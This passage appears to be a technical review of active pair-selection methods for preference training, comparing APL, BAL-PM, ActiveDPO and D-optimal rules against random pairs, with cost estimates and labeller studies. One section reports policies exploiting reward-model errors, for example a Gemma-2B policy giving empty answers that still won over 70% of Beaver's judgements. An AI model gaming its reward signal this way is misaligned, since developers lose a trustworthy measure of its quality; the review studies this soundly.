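The labellers ranged from a weak reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, to OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Between these were Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong open reward model, and Beaver, a reward model for safety. Random selection and APL used the same number of labels and training steps. The labeller in each setting also judged the trained policy's answers against the starting model's. Each figure below is the average win rate over three runs, with the standard deviation.

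| Task | Labeller | Policy | Random pairs | APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% ± 2.8 | 72.7% ± 2.2 |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% ± 3.2 | 61.5% ± 1.7 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% ± 1.2 | 66.4% ± 1.0 |
| Helpfulness | DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% ± 0.2 | 87.7% ± 2.0 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3% ± 1.3 | 64.3% ± 2.3 |
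| General instructions | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% ± 1.3 | 49.1% ± 1.5 |
| General instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% ± 2.7 | 51.6% ± 1.4 |
| General instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% ± 0.1 | 49.0% ± 0.9 |

Random pairs had a higher average win rate than APL in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, labeller and policy, and APL did better in the other ten. In six of those ten, random selection's average benchmark accuracy also fell by more than nine points, a sign that at least one run had failed badly. In the other four, APL led by two points or less.

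With labels from the GPT-5 family, random pairs beat APL in all six combinations, by 3 to 19 points. On general instructions, GPT-5 judged Qwen2.5-7B about as good after APL as before it. Oh and colleagues summarise APL's benefit over random sampling as little to none, but APL was clearly worse with the strongest labellers. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' result for the largest implicit gaps.

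### Win rates that rose as the policy got worse

Oh and colleagues also tested each policy on seven standard benchmarks, including science questions and common-sense reasoning. With DeBERTa's labels for harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B learned to produce completions that DeBERTa rated well but lost some general ability, both with random pairs and with APL. Random pairs gave a win rate of 97.9% and lowered benchmark accuracy by 5.3 points, while APL gave a win rate of 96.7% and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points.

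Some policies failed completely. When asked what naphthalene does, a Llama-3.2-3B policy trained on DeBERTa's labels replied with a remark about an election. In a Gemma-2B run with Beaver's labels, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero. From step 500 on, the policy gave empty answers to all 16 sampled prompts, yet its win rate was above 70%. Beaver may have preferred empty answers because they contain nothing harmful.

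A win rate measured by the labeller can't show which selection rule is better, because a rule could win by teaching the policy to exploit the labeller's errors faster. That probably doesn't explain random selection's lead under GPT-5, where average benchmark accuracy barely changed with either rule. But such benchmarks usually compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, so a policy that has stopped writing answers might still score well.

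### Fewer collapsed runs with APL on harmlessness

APL's clearest advantage was on harmlessness with Gemma-2B. With Beaver's labels, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.55 points (standard deviation 15.90), while APL raised it by an average of 0.06 points (standard deviation 0.36).

Random selection's average drop of about ten points probably comes from one run in which accuracy fell sharply, while accuracy in most runs changed little. Three runs with changes of −0.4, −0.4 and −27.9 would give almost exactly the reported mean and standard deviation. The table lists every combination in which either rule's average accuracy fell by more than nine points.

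| Task | Labeller | Policy | Change with random pairs | Change with APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | −11.54 ± 16.03 | −0.88 ± 0.95 |
| General instructions | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
| General instructions | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | −10.44 ± 17.88 | −0.68 ± 0.72 |
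| General instructions | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | −9.44 ± 15.78 | −9.50 ± 14.57 |
| General instructions | Skywork | Gemma-2B | −9.63 ± 17.11 | −9.40 ± 16.83 |

Random selection had such a fall in six combinations and APL in three. If each of these averages reflects one collapsed run, 6 of 81 runs collapsed with random pairs and 3 of 81 with APL, a difference that could easily be due to chance. APL may protect against collapse on harmlessness, where all three of its averages in the table stayed close to zero. On general instructions, it sometimes failed too.

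Even if APL does protect runs from collapse, that reduces the variance between runs rather than the number of labels needed. Both rules used the same number of labels, and APL didn't match a normal random run with fewer. It could save labels indirectly if a developer had to repeat collapsed runs. If one in three runs collapsed, a developer who started again each time would buy 1.5 times as many labels on average. Returning to an earlier checkpoint would waste fewer labels.

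The collapses also depended on the labeller. None of the combinations with GPT-5 models collapsed, and a person would be unlikely to keep preferring empty answers, so protection against collapse is probably worth less to a developer who buys human labels.

### What a twentyfold slower cycle costs

Oh and colleagues measured the time for one cycle of generating completions, selecting pairs and updating the policy on the new batch. On one Nvidia H200 GPU, a cycle took 8.95 seconds with random pairs and 180.93 seconds with APL, or 20.2 times as long. They conclude that even if APL brought a small gain, the extra computing time would be hard to justify. The measurement doesn't include the time or cost of labelling.

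That conclusion makes sense when labels are almost free, as they are from a reward model on the developer's own hardware. Human labels cost more, which changes the calculation. If a GPU-hour costs $3 and each cycle covers a batch of 64 labels, the break-even rule gives these thresholds.

| Price of a label | Cost per label, random pairs | Cost per label, APL | Break-even efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
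| $0.67 (human) | $0.6701 | $0.6724 | 1.003 |
| $0.0011 (GPT-4o) | $0.0012 | $0.0035 | 2.8 |
| Nothing | $0.0001 | $0.0024 | 20.2 |

APL adds about a fifth of a cent per label, so a developer who pays people to label would break even if it saved one label in 300. Even with only one label per cycle, APL would break even if random selection needed 1.21 times as many human labels. APL also adds three minutes per cycle, which is short compared with the hour or so a person needs to label 64 pairs at 57 seconds per judgement.

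Much of the overhead probably comes from the entropy score, which Muldrew and colleagues had advised leaving out. With human labels, the main argument against APL is therefore that it showed no gain in win rate, not that it slows the cycle.

### Why random pairs may have been enough

Oh and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that online training already supplies informative pairs, because the completions come from the current policy and show what it gets right and wrong. The second is that modern models learn so much before this stage that they need only a change of style, which almost any varied set of pairs can teach.

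Online generation can't be the whole explanation. Muldrew and colleagues also generated completions with the latest policy, and their margin rule still beat random selection. They restarted training from the original weights after every batch, but the margin rule also beat random selection in a small test on film reviews with one update per batch and no restarts. In Google DeepMind's experiment, which again used a simulated labeller, selecting pairs with an ensemble also beat choosing random pairs from an online policy.

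The second explanation is more plausible, since GPT-2 and Pythia are much weaker than the policies in the later test. If it is right, selection should matter less as models improve. But Oh and colleagues changed the models, tasks, labellers and training method together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Their policies had at most 7 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently in ways that are hard to predict. They used only two datasets and have not tested areas such as coding and long reasoning, where a model may need to learn more than style.

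The 2024 experiments also used fewer labels, stopping at 768, while the 2026 training settings imply about 10,000. Oh and colleagues report win rates only at the end of training, so they could have missed an early saving in labels. On film reviews, the margin rule's lead shrank from six points at 256 labels to two at 768, partly because random selection was approaching 90%. On summaries, however, the lead grew from one point to four. Win rates at several points during the 2026 runs would show whether APL helps a developer who has a budget for only a few hundred labels.

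### What the null result counts against

The 2026 test is good evidence against using the combined version of APL by default when training small, modern models online on general-purpose prompts. It also shows that gains over random pairs on models from 2024 or earlier may not carry over to newer ones. Liu and colleagues had already noted that APL's experiments covered only a few rounds. When they ran it fully online as a baseline, it needed more labels than their form of Thompson sampling.

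Oh and colleagues didn't test the margin rule on its own, so their result doesn't rule it out. We also can't infer much from it about choosing a pair from a large pool, because APL considers just two completions per prompt. The ensemble rules and DRTS choose from 16 or more completions and rely on a reward model's predicted scores, so APL's failure is only weak evidence against them.

APL also scores each pair separately, so the 128 pairs in a batch may teach the policy nearly the same thing. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, propose a rule that avoids this. For each completion, they compute the gradient of the implicit score, which describes how a small change to each of the policy's weights would change that score. They then choose the pair with the largest value of

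$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}, \qquad g = \nabla s_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla s_\theta(x,y_2)$$

The matrix $V$ sums $g\,g^\top$ over the pairs already chosen, so a pair that resembles earlier ones gets a low score. The score is close to the uncertainty term in D-optimal design, with gradients in place of fixed features. Lin and colleagues update $V$ after every choice, even within a batch, and compress each gradient to a manageable size, such as 8,192 numbers. They also scale all gradients to the same norm, because longer completions tend to have smaller gradients, so the rule would otherwise favour short answers.

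Melo et al. (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, likewise found that a simple rule based on epistemic uncertainty chose redundant pairs. They added a term that spreads the labels over more varied prompts and report needing 33% to 68% fewer labels on two datasets of human preferences. Oh and colleagues list diversity-based rules among those they have not yet tested.

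## What replays of human-labelled datasets show

Researchers can test a selection rule on real human choices without hiring labellers. They take a dataset of pairs that people have already compared, hide the labels, and reveal them in batches for the pairs the rule selects. After each batch, they retrain a reward model on all the labels revealed so far and measure its accuracy on other human-labelled pairs. They repeat the process with randomly chosen pairs and plot accuracy against the number of labels for both methods. The rule's label efficiency comes from comparing how many labels each method takes to reach the same accuracy.

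The labels in these datasets contain real human inconsistency, which simulated labellers either lack or imitate with a formula. Melo et al. put agreement between labellers at 60% to 75% for data of this kind. But a replay can only use the labels that people gave at the time, so a selection rule can't obtain a second opinion on a doubtful pair.

A replay also can't use a comparison that nobody made. Both main replays use the comparisons of Reddit post summaries that Stiennon and colleagues published in 2020, which include 92,858 training pairs. Those pairs cover about 14,000 posts, or six or seven per post, whereas a pool of 16 completions contains 120 possible pairs. These replays therefore mainly test which prompts are worth labelling, and only to a small extent which pair to choose for a given prompt.

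The dataset is also finite. Once a selection rule and random selection have each used all 92,858 labels, they have the same training data, so their curves must meet there. A saving in labels can only appear well before that point.

### An early test with no gain

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran one of the first replays with a pretrained language model. They made several copies of a 417-million-parameter model, gave each a new random last layer, and trained all of each copy's weights on its own random half of the labelled pairs. Using different halves was meant to make the copies' predictions differ where the data was inconclusive.

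For each label, the selection rule chose one of 16 randomly drawn pairs. One rule took the pair whose predicted preference was closest to 50%. Another took the pair on which the copies disagreed most, as infomax does. A version of Thompson sampling picked a copy at random and took the pair that copy scored highest. With 1,024 or 4,096 labels, none of these rules did significantly better than random selection on Reddit posts or on a separate test set of news articles.

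The 50% rule failed because it doesn't separate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between people, which Gleave and Irving found varies a lot between pairs. The ensemble was supposed to solve this problem. To find out why it didn't, they trained a reward model on all the human labels and used it as a labeller whose true preference probabilities they knew. They then checked whether the ensemble's copies disagreed most where their predictions were most wrong. The rank correlation was only 0.25 with three copies and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement between copies explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

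They suspect that the copies were too similar because all started from the same pretrained model. A comparable variance rule had worked in about three quarters of an earlier set of robotics and Atari tasks. Pretraining reduces the number of labels a model needs, but it may also remove the disagreement that active learning depends on.

The experiment could easily have missed a moderate saving, though. Even with all 92,858 labels, a model of this size agreed with people on only 61.8% of the Reddit test pairs (95% confidence interval ±3 points), compared with 50% for guessing. A rule that saved a third of the labels might have raised accuracy by less than the variation between training runs.

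### Why a batch fills up with near-copies

Melo et al. replayed the same Reddit data in 2024 and identified another problem, redundancy within a batch. Their baseline, *Bayesian active learning by disagreement* (BALD), scores a pair by how much its label should reveal about which member of an ensemble is right:

$$U = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

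Here $p_k$ is the probability, according to member $k$, that the first completion wins, and $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. In the earlier example with four heads, the predictions for the tax answers were 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. Their average has an entropy of 0.69, and the individual predictions have an average entropy of 0.41, so $U$ is 0.28. For the two jokes, $U$ is almost zero.

This score assumes that the model learns from each label before the rule chooses the next pair, but with human labellers, a developer has to send out hundreds of pairs at once. Suppose ten pairs about the same post all have a $U$ of 0.28. BALD selects all ten, although the first label or two might settle most of the disagreement and make the rest nearly useless. Scoring whole batches jointly would prevent this, but the number of possible batches is enormous, and even approximate methods are slow.

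In practice, only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct, and the first batch included some posts more than ten times.

BAL-PM, the method that Melo et al. propose, adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already selected. It picks the pair with the highest value of

$$U(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta\Big(\log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\Big)$$

A language model turns each prompt into a vector. $D(x)$ is twice the distance from prompt $x$ to its 13th-nearest neighbour in the whole dataset, so it is large for unusual prompts. $n(x)$ is the number of selected pairs whose prompts lie within $D(x)/2$ of $x$, including other pairs about the same post. The digamma function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm, and $\beta$ and $d$ are settings. The bonus comes from an estimate of the entropy of the selected prompts, which is high when they are spread widely.

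Melo et al. set $\beta$ to 0.01 and $d$ to 1. The first selected pair near a prompt lowers that prompt's score by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the third by 0.0033, for a total of about 0.029 after ten. Suppose one pair has $U = 0.030$ and its prompt has ten selected neighbours, while another has $U = 0.015$ and its prompt is equally unusual but has none. BALD would select the first pair because its $U$ is higher, but BAL-PM would select the second because the penalty reduces the first pair's score to about 0.001.

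BAL-PM updates these counts after every choice but leaves $U$ unchanged until the batch is complete. Each update takes little compute because it only involves counting neighbours, not retraining the ensemble. The bonus matters most at the start, and differences in $U$ gain influence as the selected pairs cover more of the prompts.

### What BAL-PM saved

The ensemble consisted of small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model. The rule chose 320 pairs in each of 75 rounds, for a total of about 24,000 labels. Melo et al. measured the average log probability that the reward model gave to people's choices on the test pairs. Unlike accuracy, this also depends on how confident each prediction is.

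BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same result on Reddit posts (a label efficiency of 1.5) and 68% fewer on news articles (3.1). All the labels it selected came from the Reddit data, and the news articles served only as a test set of 2,284 comparisons. The higher figure therefore reflects how well a reward model carries over to new material, not how many labels a developer would save by labelling news summaries.

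A plausible reason for the difference is that random pairs from the Reddit data resemble the Reddit test set, which makes random selection hard to beat there. A wider variety of prompts should help more when the test material is different. BALD also beat random selection on the news articles but had no advantage on Reddit posts.

The saving on Reddit posts stayed at 31% to 33% when Melo et al. used language models with 70 billion and 140 billion parameters. BALD still did no better than random selection, so using a larger model didn't solve the redundancy problem. Both parts of BAL-PM's score were necessary. Choosing pairs only for the variety of their prompts worked less well, and so did replacing $U$ with a measure that also counts noise in people's choices.

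These results partly answer Gleave and Irving's by showing that an ensemble's disagreement can save human labels if the selection rule also avoids repetition. But redundancy probably wasn't the main problem in their experiment, where the rule chose each pair from a fresh random sample of 16. With 14,000 posts in the dataset, such samples rarely contain the same post twice, and one post can't fill a batch as it did with BALD. Poor uncertainty estimates and limited room for improvement are better explanations for their result.

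Labelling one random pair per post, with no ensemble, might achieve part of the same saving. Random selection from this dataset repeats posts too. If every post had the same number of pairs, 14,000 random labels would cover only about 9,300 of the 14,000 posts, while one label per post would cover them all. Melo et al. don't include this rule among their baselines, so it isn't clear how much of the 33% comes from avoiding repeated posts and how much from finding uncertain pairs. In a new project with one pair per prompt, random selection wouldn't repeat prompts.

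With 24,000 labels, BAL-PM got about the same result as training on all 92,858, almost three quarters fewer. The reduction relative to random selection is smaller, because random selection wouldn't have needed the whole dataset either. At a label efficiency of 1.5, it would have needed about 36,000 labels.

The label counts also leave out the validation set of 33,083 human-labelled pairs, which Melo et al. used to tune the rules and decide when to stop training. These labels were available for every rule, so the comparison between rules is still fair. But a developer starting with no labels would have to buy some for validation or do without.

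The computing costs are small. Each experiment took about a day on one GPU, which would cost about $72 at $3 an hour. If random selection needed 24,000 labels at $0.67 each, using a third fewer would save about $5,400.

Melo et al. trained only reward models. They argue that better predictions of human choices should lead to better policies, and support this with a toy problem whose prompts and completions are single numbers. A replay can't easily test this claim on real text, because a newly trained policy generates completions that nobody has labelled.

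### Human datasets with simulated labels

Some experiments start from a human-labelled dataset but don't use its labels for training. Shen and colleagues took prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness and had three language models write ten new completions for each prompt. Existing reward models gave all the labels, so the results contain no human judgements.

In each round, Shen and colleagues drew 500 prompts and 20,000 candidate pairs, then used a rule to select 125 to 1,000 of the pairs for labelling. They compared random selection with seven other rules.

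| Rule | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Entropy | Predicted preference close to 50% |
| Maximum difference | Widest predicted quality gap |
| Design matrix | Varied feature differences, whatever the predicted winner |
| Coreset | A small set that would train nearly the same model as all the pairs |
| BatchBALD | A batch that is informative as a whole |
| D-optimal | Varied feature differences and an unpredictable label |
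| Past-aware D-optimal | The same, taking earlier labels into account |

Shen and colleagues tested each reward model on 500 completions to each of 2,000 new prompts, measuring how well it ranked the completions and how good its highest-scoring completion was. The two D-optimal rules did best and varied least between runs. Entropy and maximum difference both select pairs by the predicted gap, choosing near ties and wide gaps respectively, so the result favours considering the features as well. The paper shows the advantage as learning curves and doesn't estimate how many labels it saves.

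The D-optimal rules also did better with smaller batches. We would expect this if redundancy is a problem, because the model can learn from a few labels before the rule chooses more pairs. Retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes, so there was little reason to use large batches when a model did the labelling. If people did the labelling, the wait for each batch would matter more than the retraining time.

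Comparing completions across prompts improved label efficiency in most cases, with the largest gain for the entropy rule. Near ties between completions to different prompts are less likely to be near-duplicates, which would explain that larger gain.

Human labels may not bring the same improvement, because comparing completions across prompts may be harder for people than for a reward model. Also, if the reward model that produced the simulated labels was trained only on comparisons within prompts, its cross-prompt labels would partly reflect arbitrary differences between prompts.

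ActiveDPO (Lin and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) also relies on reward models for labels. It uses gradients to select pairs unlike those already chosen. The prompts came from the Reddit summaries and from WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions. People had labelled the completions in both datasets, but the policy generated new ones in every round, so Lin and colleagues labelled those with public reward models trained on human preferences.

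In each round, the policy (Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B or Qwen3-4B) wrote three completions for each of 1,000 prompts. The selection rule chose 50 of the 3,000 possible pairs, and DPO trained the policy on the labels. Policies trained on ActiveDPO's selections generally produced completions with higher average scores than policies trained on random selections, but the same reward model gave the labels and the scores, and the test used only 100 prompts per task. In one setting, ActiveDPO ended up about level with the other methods. Lin and colleagues note that selection rules tend to differ less for larger models. They report the gains as curves and do not say how many labels were saved.

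The ActiveDPO paper also compared its method with an earlier one, Active Preference Optimization, but ran the earlier method as originally designed, without generating new completions as the policy improved. ActiveDPO's lead may therefore come from fresher completions as well as better selection.

APL's results fit the argument that correcting confident mistakes helps mainly at the start. With Llama-2-7B, APL did well in the first round but later did worse than random selection, when the policy probably ranked most large-margin pairs correctly. With Gemma-2B, it did well throughout.

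Lin and colleagues trained two versions of Gemma-2B on different example answers, then trained both with DPO on each of three sets of preference data. One set gave the best result for one version and the worst for the other. Labels that a rule selected for one model may therefore be a poor choice to reuse for its successor, which matters more for expensive human labels than for cheap simulated ones.

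Kveton and colleagues (2025) also adapted D-optimal design to DPO and, according to Zhao and Jun, proved a worst-case limit on the error in the estimated logits, which are the score gaps between completions under the Bradley–Terry model. This limit supports choosing varied pairs from feedback a developer has already collected, but it doesn't show how many human labels this would save.

### Why these savings don't compare with those from large pools

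The savings with human labels look much smaller than those in the experiments with large completion pools.

| Experiment | Labeller | Pairs available per prompt | What the test measures | Label efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAL-PM, Reddit posts | People | 6 or 7 on average | Predictions of human choices | 1.5 |
| BAL-PM, news articles | People | 6 or 7 on average | Predictions of human choices | 3.1 |
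| Double Thompson sampling, 2024 | Reward model | 4,950 | Win rate of the best of 100 completions | About 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Reward model | 120 | Win rate of the trained policy | More than 10, including online training |
| DRTS with DPO, 2026 | Language model | 435 | Benchmark scores of the trained policy | At least 6 |

Human noise may not explain the whole drop from a tenfold saving to 1.5. BAL-PM had far fewer pairs to choose from for each prompt, and Gleave and Irving warn that this limit may make replays underestimate the benefit of active learning, since newly generated pairs could be more informative than those in the dataset. On the other hand, BAL-PM could skip prompts and avoid repeated posts, whereas the rules in the other three experiments chose one pair for every prompt.

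The tests also favour different selection rules. A replay measures how well the reward model predicts choices on ordinary pairs, which are the kind that random selection provides for training. Picking the best of 100 completions favours rules that compare the top ones. The same rule could therefore have a much higher label efficiency on the best-of-100 test than in a replay, even with the same labeller.

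A developer can't assume that combining varied prompts with a large pool will give a fifteenfold saving, the product of the two separate figures, because both methods may gain by avoiding the same uninformative labels.

A replay with larger pools would allow a more direct comparison. People could label all 120 pairs of 16 completions for each of 200 prompts, a total of 24,000 labels that would cost about $16,000 at $0.67 each. Researchers could then hide those labels and test infomax, double Thompson sampling, AEPO and random pairs on the same human choices. This would measure how much a large pool helps when people give the labels, although the policy would have to stay fixed.

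## What studies and pipelines with live labellers show

A replay can't show how people handle newly selected pairs, so researchers have to send those pairs to labellers during the study. Few have done this, and the clearest examples concern robots, video games and the evaluation of finished language models. Liu and colleagues used live labellers to build training data for language-model reward models, but didn't compare selected pairs with random ones.

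### Choosing video clips by disagreement

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used an early form of the variance rule to choose which pairs to send to people. They trained simulated robots to move and software agents to play Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or say that they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair.

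Three reward models, each trained on its own random resample of the labels, predicted which of two clips a person would prefer. The researchers drew ten times as many candidate pairs as people would see and kept those on which the three predictions varied most. A variance estimated from three predictions has a typical error of 100%, by the same calculation as for ten and 100 heads.

The robot tasks used 700 human labels each and the Atari games 5,500. For comparison, a program labelled clips without error using the task's true reward. On the robot tasks, human labels were usually 50% to 100% as efficient as the program's. On Atari, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 program labels, which is 40% fewer. Each human result comes from a single training run.

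Christiano and colleagues tested their selection rule by repeating the training with random pairs. In some tasks, selecting pairs by variance did worse than choosing them at random. A program gave all the labels in this test, so although people labelled selected pairs elsewhere in the study, they never labelled a matching set of random pairs.

Human labellers also caused delays that a program labelling the pairs wouldn't. Contractors labelled at uneven rates. In an online loop, the available pairs depend on what the policy is doing while labellers are working, so uneven labelling could concentrate the labels on a narrow range of behaviour. When one contractor departed from the usual schedule, a hopping robot's progress became irregular.

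Labels were cheap in this setting because people answered in three to five seconds on average. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in wages, or 0.7 cents each, and that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. A label comparing two pieces of text costs $0.67, more than 90 times as much, so language model developers have more to gain from the same reduction.

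### Questions that people can answer

A selection rule may favour pairs that people can't tell apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely at first. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would halve the range if the user answered correctly, but nobody could see the difference.

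A popular rule at the time, *volume removal*, asks the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate reward functions. With two options, it picks the pair with the highest value of

$$1 - \bar p^2 - (1-\bar p)^2 = 2\bar p(1-\bar p)$$

where $\bar p$ is the probability of choosing the first option, averaged over all the reward functions that are still plausible. The maximum is at $\bar p = 0.5$, so two identical options get the highest possible score. Gleave and Irving's 50% rule for language models has the same flaw.

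Bıyık and colleagues propose choosing by *information gain* instead, which for two options is the BALD score $U$. This score subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions, which estimates how unsure the person will be, so it favours pairs whose winner the model can't predict but a person can confidently name. In the earlier example with four heads, volume removal scores the two jokes and the two tax answers equally, while information gain picks the tax answers.

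One study compared two rules for choosing questions. It tested them with 15 people in two simulations (driving a car and tossing an object into a basket) and with 12 people watching a Fetch robot, a single arm on a mobile base. In each experiment, participants answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced them. After every question, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the options apart.

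People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). In both simulations, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that they couldn't tell apart. At the end of the simulations, participants compared two behaviours, each optimised for the preferences learned with one of the rules, and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

However, nobody in the user study answered random questions. Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with random questions only on simulated users, who gave slightly fewer wrong answers with information gain. Random questions may therefore be nearly as easy for people to answer as those chosen by information gain, and the user study mainly shows that a badly designed selection rule can make labelling harder than necessary.

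The method also assumes that how hard a person finds a comparison depends only on the gap in scores. Two legal answers may differ greatly in quality because of one wrong clause, yet take a labeller ten minutes to compare. The paper's second proposal could deal with this. The developer subtracts a penalty from each question's expected information and stops asking when no question's expected information exceeds its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues tested this only in simulation, with a penalty that was lower for pairs differing mainly in one feature. For text, the penalty could be the predicted reading time.

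### Fewer ties when people compare models

People also compare completions to find out which of two finished models is better. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried to do this with fewer judgements by showing annotators the most revealing prompts first (*Which Prompts Make The Difference?*). Each model wrote one completion per prompt, so the method chooses prompts rather than pairs from a pool.

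For each prompt, they measured how much the token probabilities of the two completions differed, using Kullback–Leibler divergence or cross-entropy. They expected larger differences to produce fewer ties. A tie could mean that annotators called both completions good or both bad, or that their votes were nearly even. Up to ten annotators took part in each comparison of two models, and they agreed with one another about 70% of the time.

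| Models compared | Change in ties, Kullback–Leibler divergence | Change in ties, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 11B and 3B | −54.6% | −51.2% |
| Dolly, 12B and 7B | −22.4% | −6.8% |
| Flan-T5 11B and Dolly 12B | +1.4% | −9.9% |

The figures compare the top 20% of prompts with prompts in random order. The method worked best on two sizes of Flan-T5 and did little when the models came from different families. Boubdir and colleagues explain that people find unrelated models easier to tell apart, which leaves fewer ties to remove. They measured the saving by reordering judgements they had already collected.

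The order of the prompts also affected which model seemed better. In both comparisons within a family, the weaker model was ahead after 30% of the judgements when prompts were in random order, whereas the stronger model was ahead early on when they were reordered. This result is useful for Flan-T5, where the final ratings were 65 Elo points apart, but matters less for Dolly, where the two models were nearly tied at six points apart, equivalent to a 51% win rate.

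Comparing two models on prompts where they differ sharply helps show which is better, but exaggerates its advantage on ordinary prompts. Choosing such prompts also doesn't necessarily suit training, because a reward model learns little from labels on pairs with an obvious winner.

### How many votes a close pair needs

Boubdir and colleagues found 70% agreement, which is within the usual range of 60% to 75%. Such averages combine easy and hard pairs, so agreement should be lower when a rule selects close pairs.

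Suppose that two labellers agree 55% of the time on a close pair and 75% of the time on a clearer one. If each independently picks the better completion with probability $q$, they agree with probability $a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which gives

$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

A majority of $n$ labellers, where $n$ is odd, is then right with probability $\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$.

| Pair | Two labellers agree | Each picks the better completion | Votes for a majority that is right 90% of the time | Cost at $0.67 per vote |
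|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 55% | 66% | 17 | $11.39 |
| Clearer | 75% | 85% | 3 | $2.01 |

Fifteen votes on the close pair give 89.9%, just short of the target. This treats 55% and 75% as the rates at which two labellers agree. If they are instead each labeller's chance of being right, the requirement rises to seven votes for the clearer pair and more than 160 for the close one.

A developer training a reward model doesn't need a reliable answer for every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one label on each of 17 equally informative pairs provides as much information as 17 labels on one of them, and covers more material. Repeated labels make more sense for a test set, where each answer has to be reliable.

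Another option is to let labellers say that two completions are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues model this with a threshold $\delta$ for the smallest difference people notice:

$$P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(y_1)\,P(y_2), \qquad P(y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\delta - (r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores, and $P(y_2)$ has the same form with the scores swapped. With $\delta = 1$, the value in their simulations, people call two completions with the same score equal 46% of the time. When the scores differ by 3, they do so 10% of the time and choose the worse option 2% of the time, compared with 5% if they have to pick a side. The extra option consistently reduced wrong answers from simulated users. The developer can also learn from an "equal" answer that the gap is small, which a forced choice doesn't show.

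People make mistakes on clear pairs too. Christiano and colleagues assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, however wide the gap. At a gap of 4, this lowers the chance of a correct label from 98% to 93%, and it stays below 95% at any gap.

There is less evidence about how long labelling takes. Christiano and colleagues found that people took a while to understand very short clips, and that for longer clips, judging time grew roughly linearly with length. Bıyık and colleagues asked people how easy a choice was, which doesn't show how long it took. We therefore can't yet say how many extra seconds people need to judge a close pair of completions.

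### Where Skywork-Reward-V2 used human labels

Liu and colleagues started from 40 million preference pairs in public datasets, most of which already had labels of uncertain quality. Going by the pace they report, their labellers made roughly 80,000 to 120,000 judgements. Language models and reward models, guided by those judgements, then filtered the collection down to 26 million pairs.

The first stage ran in eight rounds. People verified a *gold* set, which the researchers used to test the reward model. Language models labelled a larger *silver* set, which they used to train it. In each round, the researchers looked up where the reward model had gone wrong on the gold set and searched the unverified data for similar pairs. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the human label, the number of similar pairs they retrieved was

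$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A gold pair that the reward model got wrong led to eight new pairs, one with $p = 0.6$ to four, and one with $p = 0.9$ to a single pair.

Several language models, rather than people, voted on each retrieved pair after reading similar examples that people had labelled. The pipeline actively selected which pairs got AI labels, guided by human labels. Liu and colleagues describe no comparable rule for choosing which pairs people verify.

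The second stage used no human labour. Language models judged a pair again only if the best reward model from the first stage disagreed with its existing label. The researchers also trained a separate reward model only on the human-verified pairs to further check the existing labels.

In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the starting data didn't improve the reward model, while adding filtered pairs improved it steadily. Swapping the winner and loser in the pairs that filtering had discarded, then adding those pairs to the final training data, raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

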